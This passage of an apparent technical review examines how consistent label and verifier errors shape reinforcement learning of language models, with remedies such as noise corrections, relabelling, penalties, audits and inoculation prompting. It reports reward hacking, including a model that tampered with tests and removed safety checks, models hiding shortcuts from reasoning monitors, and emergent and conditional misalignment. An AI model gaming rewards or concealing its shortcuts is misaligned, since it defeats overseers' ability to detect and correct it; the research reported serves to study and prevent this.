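Once the model discovered a bias, how fast it exploited it depended partly on how well it could produce the rewarded feature. The required layout spread slowly, and the model produced it only 66% of the time when Wang and colleagues directly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. The model did not exploit the bias in two settings, blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time.

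### Training on written reasoning

Training can also act on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google estimated the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task. During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

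When training discourages reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can respond by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. In this run, it mentioned them less. The arithmetic models had similarly stopped using a format that their verifier rejected, with almost no loss of accuracy. But mentions of shortcuts are useful, because a person or program that monitors a model's reasoning relies on them to find shortcuts. One small run doesn't show how large the effect would be in a full-scale model.

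### How widely the pattern holds

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure matters more than its rate. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can't trigger either lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. They put wrong answer keys that follow a model's own mistakes in this last group.

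The survey includes cases with naturally occurring flaws. In one, an AI judge tended to accept empty opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, incomplete tests for programming tasks raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on separate tests. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy never learned to trigger them.

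The error rate still matters, even when errors are random. In one study with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Gupta and Joshi's rule therefore predicts the kind of damage better than it predicts the amount.

The evidence is also narrower than one might expect from 58 studies. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and applied it to results other researchers had already obtained, so the studies agree partly because of how they were classified. The training experiments relied heavily on Qwen models, mostly used mathematics, and rarely included models above 32 billion parameters. Several central results, including those on rubric judges, come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

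The survey mostly did not cover reward models fitted to human preferences. The same feedback loop should operate there, since a policy can learn any feature that raises its score, but the survey doesn't establish how often this leads to collapse. Gupta and Joshi also found no theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework that could help by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

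## How errors on one category affect answers to other questions

The formula for the optimal policy treats each question separately, but a real network shares its parameters between questions. Training on the wrong labels in category S can therefore spread the error to other questions, and training on correct labels for other questions can repair answers in S.

### How one update changes two answers

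Suppose a model gives each question a margin, which is positive if the model favours the wrong answer and negative if it favours the right one. It calculates the margin from the question's features, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the network:

margin(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training on question A moves w along φ(A), in proportion to the error on A. The margin on another question B therefore changes by

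step size × error on A × φ(A) · φ(B)

The last factor is the similarity between the two questions. If every list of features has length 1, the similarity is 1 for questions the model represents identically and 0 for questions with unrelated features. The features of a deep network also change during training, but the same formula holds for a small step if φ lists how sensitive the margin is to each parameter.

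Suppose questions A and B have a similarity of 0.6 and both margins start at 0. Labellers share a misconception about A, so their label sets a target margin of +1 on A. If training includes only A, fitting this label moves the margin on B to +0.6. The model now favours the wrong answer to B, even though nobody mislabelled B.

Now suppose training also includes correct labels for B, with a target margin of −1, and B comes up nine times as often as A. Each update on B also lowers the margin on A, by 0.6 times as much as it lowers the margin on B. At first these updates outweigh the wrong label on A, and the model favours the right answer there. But some set of weights fits both the wrong label on A and the correct label on B, and the model reaches it with enough training. The table shows the margin on A when training minimises squared error in very small steps.

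| Similarity of A and B | Lowest margin on A during training | Margin on A after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (at the start) | +1 |
| 0.6 | −0.30 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | +1 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The repair is permanent only if the model can't distinguish the two questions. Otherwise the model eventually returns to the wrong answer, but this takes longer when the questions are more similar. It takes more than four times as long at a similarity of 0.9 as at 0.6.

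There is some evidence for this mechanism in large networks. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. They recorded the models' activations on the training prompts and on other prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The more a prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation between prompts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. These figures measure changes in activations, not how many answers changed.

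### Students that outperform their supervisors

The best-known evidence of repair comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model, or student, often became more accurate than its supervisor, which they call weak-to-strong generalisation.

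They measured the improvement against a copy of the student trained on correct labels:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Recovery was weakest on the task closest to feedback training, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

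Students also learned more of their supervisors' errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy, which requires gold labels to identify, would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on preferences and 15 more on the language tasks. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image-recognition networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected labels early in training, but overtraining could then make the student worse.

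*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater student capacity and stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on complicated solutions) as other conditions for repair. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simplified model that a student can learn the easy part of a task from its teacher while keeping what it already knows about the hard part. On category S, a language model that learned the facts about the Great Wall in pre-training might similarly learn a helpful manner from its labellers without learning their misconception.

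However, training on correct answers to easy questions may not improve answers to much harder ones. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones their performance stayed the same or fell slightly.

### Mistakes a student cannot fit

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which a student model corrects errors in its training labels. This condition, called expansion, requires wrongly labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. If the student also tends to give neighbours the same answer, it can't copy a mistake without getting many correctly labelled examples wrong.

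Their example is a crude rule for film reviews, which labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". Suppose ten reviews make the same complaint about a film. Eight contain "horrible", so the rule correctly labels them negative. The other two praise an "incredible" cast before making the complaint, so the rule labels them positive. A student that judges reviews by their overall meaning will give all ten the same label. Negative fits the labels best, since it contradicts only two of them while positive contradicts eight, and it is also the right answer. A student that looks only for the two words can match all ten labels, but it learns the rule's mistakes too.

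For a student that always treats neighbours alike, their Theorem 4.1 gives

true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5 × c)

Here α is the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half. The number c measures expansion, which roughly means that any large share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. If c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student's true error must be lower than its disagreement with the labels. Without expansion, the limit on the true error is that disagreement plus α.

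Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, with a simple classifier that used sentence representations from a pre-trained model. Among negative reviews, the rule mislabelled 11%, the measured c was 0.85, and the student's error was 4%. Among positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33%, c was 0.50, and the student's error was 35%. As the theory had predicted, the student repaired errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones, within the same training run. This is only one task, and the researchers could only approximate c.

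### Errors that cover a whole category

Training on similar questions may not correct an error that covers a recognisable category, because those questions are usually mislabelled too. For example, if a user says they believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a paraphrase of the question still contains that belief, and labellers still prefer the answer that agrees with it. A version of the question that doesn't state the belief may have a correct label, but that label won't help if the model responds to stated beliefs and so treats the two versions differently.

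Another result leads to the same conclusion. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict numbers and minimise squared error. If the student can represent the truth, and any mixture of two functions it can represent is also available to it, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training. The functions that the student can represent include the truth, and training finds the one nearest to the supervisor's labels. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the student's squared error is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. If the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's is at most 3. If the student can reproduce the labels exactly, the misfit is zero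 and no improvement is guaranteed.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a student inherits when several supervisors label the data. For the main kind of linear student they study, the squared error has two parts:

student's error = its error with perfect labels + the part of the labels' error that it can represent

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases. The student's error is 3 if most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if most of it lies inside. Labels of the same accuracy can therefore produce a student better or worse than its supervisors. Li and Cai also prove that, even with unlimited unlabelled data, it isn't always possible to tell which supervisors a student should learn from.

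A student with a feature that marks category S can represent the labellers' error there exactly, so it learns the whole error, as the flexible reward model did in the running example. If its features only partly separate S from other questions, it learns part of the error. These results assume fixed features and squared loss, so they only suggest what happens in full fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues tested the effect directly by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors on different examples. One set had errors on random examples, and another had them on the longest prompts, which are a recognisable category. The student model often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. It began to copy the errors on the longest prompts much sooner than it copied a weak model's natural errors.

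An extreme version of the experiment added a sentence to every prompt stating what the supervisor thought, so the student could match the labels by repeating it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. A method that encourages the student to stay confident in its own answers had recovered around 80% of the gap on the original tasks, but it recovered only about 5% here. Labellers who side with the user's stated belief create a similar shortcut, because the prompt already contains the answer they will prefer.

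Human errors may also be easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably have detailed internal representations of human behaviour, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had no features for predicting a weak model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but that trend may not hold for popular misconceptions, which are discussed at length in pre-training text.

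### Broad misbehaviour from narrow wrong answers

Errors can also spread to questions on very different subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then responded maliciously to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising the enslavement of humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that wrong rewards can also cause emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning on questions from one domain at a time: code, health, law or car maintenance. An AI grader rewarded inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate answers in others. They then tested the models on 44 prompts about varied subjects, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. They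 counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training continued, and the effect was considerable in many of the domains. They also became less coherent, so the researchers compared versions from before incoherent responses exceeded 5%. A reward is a single number and can't describe how a malicious assistant behaves, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned this behaviour in some form and that the rewards only brought it out.

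Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. When the researchers instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on example responses, safety training made little difference. Their explanation is that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. This agrees with the optimisation formulas, in which a reward can only amplify answers that the policy already gives with some probability.

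Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 responses and varied the share that were wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health responses were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. Smaller shares are not necessarily safe, because the researchers tested only a few mixtures, and they note that much smaller amounts of deliberately harmful data have changed models in other studies. The figures come from fine-tuning on example responses, so they don't apply directly to preference labels.

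### The persona account

Training a model on bad advice about brake pads can affect its answer to an unrelated question about ruling the world. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because the same kind of character would give both bad answers. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice leads the model to imitate the characters who would give it, because this makes the rewarded answers more likely. Those characters also behave badly in other situations, so the model does too.

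To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One of the features that became more active responds most strongly to text by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Increasing this feature in the original model made it misaligned, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Some of the reasoning models trained on wrong rewards described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

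*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and examined where such features come from. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security made 17–35% of the models' responses misaligned. Increasing a single feature in a well-behaved model raised the rate of misaligned responses to as high as 62%, while increasing randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

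They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most strongly, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful plans. Training on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, which suggests that their content alone was not enough. Training did make models misaligned when a language model first turned the same content into questions and answers.

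These results support the account's claim that persona features control the misbehaviour. They also show that malicious content alone does not explain why training activates these features, and that the form or wording of the answers matters. Feedback training uses questions and answers that the model wrote itself, so in form it resembles the synthetic data more than the web documents.

### When narrow training stays narrow

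Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate changed during training, hoping that some runs would learn bad financial advice as well as others without harming other behaviour. On the larger sets of test questions, no run was more than about 5 points out of 100 better than another run that had learned the advice less well. They cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a model can learn to be misaligned in general more efficiently and stably than in only one domain.

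The effect on other questions is uneven. After fine-tuning, average harmlessness scores on individual questions could range from 73 to 99 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict these scores from the model's activations before fine-tuning, so some questions were more susceptible than others from the start.

Harmful behaviour can also stay narrow. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, and it misbehaved only towards the 2% of users who rewarded misbehaviour. Its training included many examples of good answers to other users, whereas the emergent misalignment experiments usually train on bad answers alone. The choice of training prompts can therefore limit how far harmful behaviour spreads.

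Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says that why it spreads so broadly is still contested. It cites evidence that scores for the same answers change substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual test does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

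The two papers' caution also applies to evidence that misalignment can be repaired quickly. Wang and colleagues trained a model that insecure code had made misaligned for 35 steps on correct answers. Secure code reduced misaligned responses to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But after more training, the model that had received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that had received secure code. Correct labels on another subject had mostly removed the broad misalignment but left more of the original error than correct labels on code did. In *An Emergent Mirage*, similarly fast recovery depended largely on differences in response length. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

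### Honest mistakes and deliberately bad answers

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write both obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and subtly wrong advice with more technical detail. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment, so an error need not be obvious to affect answers to other questions. But even the subtle errors were deliberate. A labeller who is honestly mistaken prefers answers that a sincere but misinformed person would give, and these may not strengthen a malicious character at all.

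Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on real data written by people, including about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 pieces of insecure code from real projects. Some of the models gave misaligned responses, but these models were also incoherent. Once they excluded incoherent models, fewer than 1% of responses from the safety-trained GPT-4o were misaligned. Flawed datasets did only slightly more harm than sound ones, and did not do so consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active.

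When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the human datasets, the models trained on the new versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. This suggests that some of the bad responses had come from human wording that the model would not have used itself. The result gives no sign that this unfamiliar wording had kept people's mistakes from doing more harm.

Zhang and colleagues reached a different result with chemistry questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They trained one model on the most upvoted answer to each question and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, and the model trained on downvoted answers was worse. The quality of the answers may explain the difference between the two models, but wrong content can't be the whole cause of the misalignment, because the most upvoted answers are presumably mostly right. Fine-tuning may have weakened the models' earlier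 safety training, which can happen even with harmless data. The researchers' alignment score also depends partly on coherence, so it may have counted some confused answers as misaligned.

In a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks because its grader did not detect tampering with the tests. By the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time, but none of its responses to the 44 prompts were misaligned. It was, however, more dishonest in other ways than a model trained with a stricter grader. It more often answered confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and more often removed safety checks that blocked its goal. Vetter and colleagues cite later studies in which badly specified rewards, including some that seemed harmless, did lead to broader misalignment.

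None of the experiments described here shows that honest labeller mistakes confined to one category make a model broadly misaligned through reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the wrong rewards came from graders instructed to favour inaccuracy, and the human data consisted of example responses. The models were also from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

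Honest mistakes may spread less dramatically. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joshi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated facts. If truthfulness can spread like this, a habit of repeating popular misconceptions might too. For category S, the persona account would then predict more agreement with false beliefs on topics that labellers judge well, rather than malicious answers, so a test made up of questions about malice would miss the effect.

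## Finding, correcting and tolerating consistent errors

Remedies for consistent errors differ mainly in what the developer needs to know or have. For some, the verifier's error rate is enough. For others, the developer must know which category is affected, have a trusted checker, or be able to describe the flaw that training would teach. A proposal based on debate assumes only that people are wrong on a small share of questions, and nobody has to know which ones.

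### Knowing only the error rate

Suppose a verifier has a false positive rate FP and a false negative rate FN, and both are the same for every question. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The backward correction adjusts each reward so that, on average, it equals the reward a perfect verifier would give. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the same idea and write it as

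corrected reward = (verdict − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

where the verdict is 1 or 0. If FP is 10% and FN is 20%, an accepted answer gets +1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their corrected rewards average 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so theirs average 0.

The forward correction needs only FN. It weights accepted and rejected answers differently so that the average update points in the right direction. If FN is 20%, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. The average weight is then zero for right answers and, if FP is 10%, −0.7 for wrong ones. A different FP would change how strongly training discourages wrong answers, but not the direction of the average update. To estimate FN during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. Rechecking about 10%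 of them is enough, according to Gupta and Joshi.

Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction, because its advantages are the same for the original and the corrected rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division. In Dr. GRPO, the correction divides every advantage by 1 − FP − FN. The KL penalty stays the same, so this has the same effect as raising the optimisation strength β. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe the correction by Cai's team as effectively a change in learning rate.

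With simulated random errors at these rates, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for error-free rewards. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%. That is higher than the 65.7% the model reached with error-free rewards, so part of the gain must come from something other than correcting errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but stronger optimisation could also explain the extra gain. With real reward models as verifiers, the correction raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points in mathematics and by 0.1 and 1.5 points in programming.

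The error rates come from a held-out fifth of the training problems, about 1,500, half of which were given deliberately corrupted answers. The method therefore needs gold labels, although far fewer than training on gold labels alone would require. Corrupted answers may also be easier to reject than a policy's real mistakes, in which case the measured false positive rate would be too low.

None of this helps with category S. Suppose S makes up 10% of answers, and a verifier is wrong about 80% of answers in S and 10% of answers elsewhere. Its overall false positive and false negative rates are both 17%.

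| Average reward | Right answers in S | Wrong answers in S | Right answers elsewhere | Wrong answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty verifier | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Corrected with the overall rates | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the overall rates, the correction increases the lead of wrong answers in S from 0.60 to 0.91. It scales all the rewards by the same positive factor, so it can't reverse a preference on one group of questions. With S's own rates, 1 − FP − FN is −0.6, so dividing by it reverses the preference, as it should. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates vary by question in their theory, but they assume that FP and FN always sum to less than one. In their experiments, they use a single pair of rates for all questions, and they leave question-dependent rates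 to future work.

The forward correction was one of the five GRPO variants that failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys. They gave it the true share of wrong keys, but that share doesn't show which questions have them. On the uncorrected database questions from BIRD, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected data, and one model did significantly worse than with ordinary GRPO.

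### Relabelling a known category

A developer who knows which category is affected can collect gold labels for it. In the running example, S makes up 10% of the comparisons, and relabelling a randomly chosen share g of it reduces the share of wrong labels in S from 80% to 80% × (1 − g). Relabelling 37.5% of S (3.75% of all comparisons) brings the reward gap to zero, and relabelling 87.5% (8.75% of all comparisons) brings it to −2.20, the same as on other questions. A gap of zero keeps training from making the policy worse on S, but the policy would still answer 20% of those questions wrongly.

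Relabelling must be done by people or systems that don't share the original labellers' mistake. The evidence for it is good where suitable experts exist. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy for wrong answer keys.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

If relabelling is too expensive, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues ask how large this penalty has to be. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce.

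Let m_agree and m_correct be the average values of exp(βr) for the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by exp(−βλ), so

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m_agree / m_correct) × exp(−βλ)

The odds stay the same if the last two factors multiply to 1. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m_agree / m_correct)

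Their Theorem 6 states that this is the right penalty whenever it is positive, and that otherwise no penalty is needed.

We can show that no other policy is closer by splitting the KL divergence into two parts. One part depends on the share of agreeing answers, and the other on how probability is divided within the agreeing answers and within the correcting ones. A constant penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two agreeing answers or of two correcting ones, so the second part is zero. The first part grows as the share of agreeing answers moves away from the share that ordinary training would produce. If ordinary training would produce a larger share than the base policy's, the closest allowed share is the base policy's.

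On S, every wrong answer agrees with the user and scores ln 4 more than every right one. The ratio m_agree / m_correct is therefore 4^β, so the penalty λ is ln 4, or 1.39, at every β, which cancels the reward gap. At β = 2, the penalty reduces the policy's error rate on S from 80% to 20% and its overall error rate from 8.3% to 2.3%. To make training improve answers on S as much as on other questions, the developer would need a penalty of 3.58, the whole weight on agreement in the two-feature reward model.

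When scores vary within a group, the penalty needed depends on β. In the earlier example with a few very persuasive wrong answers, the required penalty λ is zero at β = 1, 0.06 at β = 2 and 0.50 at β = 3. A penalty large enough for weak training can therefore be too small for strong training.

Calculating λ separately for each question would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new questions. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false-belief questions, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement can still become more common on some questions if it becomes less common on others.

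Any such penalty needs a detector for false beliefs and the answers that agree with them. If the detector mistakes true beliefs for false ones, the penalty will fall on right answers. A policy can also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. If the detector misses one in ten of the agreeing answers in S, with those misses being 2% of the base policy's answers there, a policy trained with a penalty of 1.39 would still be wrong on 38% of S at β = 2 and on 65% at β = 3, mostly through answers the detector misses.

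Shapira and colleagues have not tested their minimal penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. That result supports penalties in general, but it doesn't show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of training's benefits than a cruder penalty.

### Trusted checks on some training steps

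An accurate verifier may be too slow or expensive to use all the time. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the faulty verifier had made accuracy level off too early, using the perfect one on every tenth training step mostly solved the problem and only delayed training. The same schedule slowed the collapse in accuracy that other faulty verifiers had caused, but preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step.

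In most cases, the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty verifier but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, and the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

The errors in these experiments depended on the answers, whereas a verifier that is wrong about a category of questions could consistently counteract the trusted checker. On S, the faulty verifier in the table gives wrong answers a lead of 0.60, while a perfect verifier gives right answers a lead of 1. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the trusted checker outweighs the faulty one only if it handles more than 37.5% of the steps. This is the same share as for relabelling, because both methods replace wrong judgements at random.

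Using the trusted checker mainly on category S would be more efficient. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result for models trained on their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Finding an unknown category

Someone has to find the category before any remedy can use it. The most direct method is an audit, in which experts supply gold labels for a sample of comparisons and the developer calculates the error rate for each kind of question. In the running example, the overall error rate of 17% could easily be ordinary noise, but the breakdown would show the 80% error rate on S.

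A small sample can be enough to reveal an error this large. If a developer checks 20 randomly chosen comparisons from S, there is a 99.7% chance that more than half will have wrong labels. In a category where 10% of labels are wrong, this would happen less than once in a million audits, so a developer could check thousands of categories with few false alarms. The number of gold labels needed is a greater problem. If the affected category made up one comparison in a thousand, an audit that sampled at random would need about 20,000 gold labels to include 20 from it. The developer also has to divide the questions in a way that separates the affected ones. An audit by subject would scatter them, putting false beliefs about the Great Wall under history, sugar under nutrition and muscle under biology.

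Gupta and Joshi report several audits in which breaking down the results showed where verifiers' errors were concentrated. Rule-based checkers recognised 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. Another verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. For programming tasks, checking 16 sampled answers per task predicted which tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

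The trained model's results need a similar breakdown. In one group of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy with one attempt stayed level or rose. Audits can also look for the behaviour that training has rewarded. In the study of rubric judges with planted biases, an AI agent that inspected the training runs without seeing the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited a bias.

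Some effects appear only when a test question resembles the affected training questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

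The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. In models first trained on insecure code, further training on 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the effect. These examples were deliberately harmful, unlike honest labeller mistakes, but the results show that adding good data can hide a category's effect from general tests without removing it.

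### Tracing a reward back to its labels

When an audit finds a wrong answer with a high score, the developer may want to know which labels caused it. Influence functions estimate how much a fitted model's output would change if one training example were missing, without refitting the model. For the reward gap on S, the estimate is

change in gap ≈ slope of the removed label's loss / (number of labels × average curvature)

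The curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes with the gap. In the running example it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per comparison. Suppose S has 1,000 comparisons, with 800 labels for the wrong answer and 200 for the right one, so the total curvature is 160. The loss has a slope of −0.2 for a wrong-answer label, so removing one lowers the gap by 0.2/160, or 0.00125. The slope is 0.8 for a right-answer label, so removing one raises the gap by 0.8/160, or 0.005. Refitting the model after removing one label of either kind gives almost exactly the same figures.

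The calculation shows two difficulties with consistent errors. First, each wrong label has only a tiny effect, so the developer would have to remove 600 of the 800 to bring the gap to zero. Second, each of the 200 right labels has four times as much influence as a wrong one, because it disagrees with the majority. A developer who removed unusually influential labels as mistakes would therefore make the reward model worse. The developer has to start the trace from a gold label, which shows whether the gap should go up or down.

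Tracing is most useful when an error has spread through a shared feature. If the reward model favours agreement on a topic that labellers judge well, such as the size of the Pacific, an influence calculation can trace this back to labels about the Great Wall. Auditing the Pacific labels alone would not reveal the error. But in a large model, the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too large to calculate exactly, so the ranking of labels is only as reliable as the approximation used.

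### Asking for the flaw during training

Sometimes a developer can describe the flaw that the labels encourage, but correcting the labels is impractical. With inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the wrong labels in place and adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the flaw. The developer removes the instruction when people use the model. The idea is that the model learns to show the flaw when told to, and is less likely to show it by default.

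Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. In one, on sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model's response praised it. The user was always right in the training data, but the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding a statement such as "the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.

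Another setting used restaurant reviews selected so that those mentioning ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. A model trained on them did badly on test reviews with the opposite pattern. When the training prompts stated that reviews about ambience have higher ratings, the model regained most of the lost accuracy. This is encouraging for category S, because the misleading pattern there also depends on a property of the question.

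A developer could add the same instruction to a whole dataset without identifying the faulty examples. When Wichers and colleagues added such instructions to data without the flaw, they found no significant loss of performance on the intended tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions.

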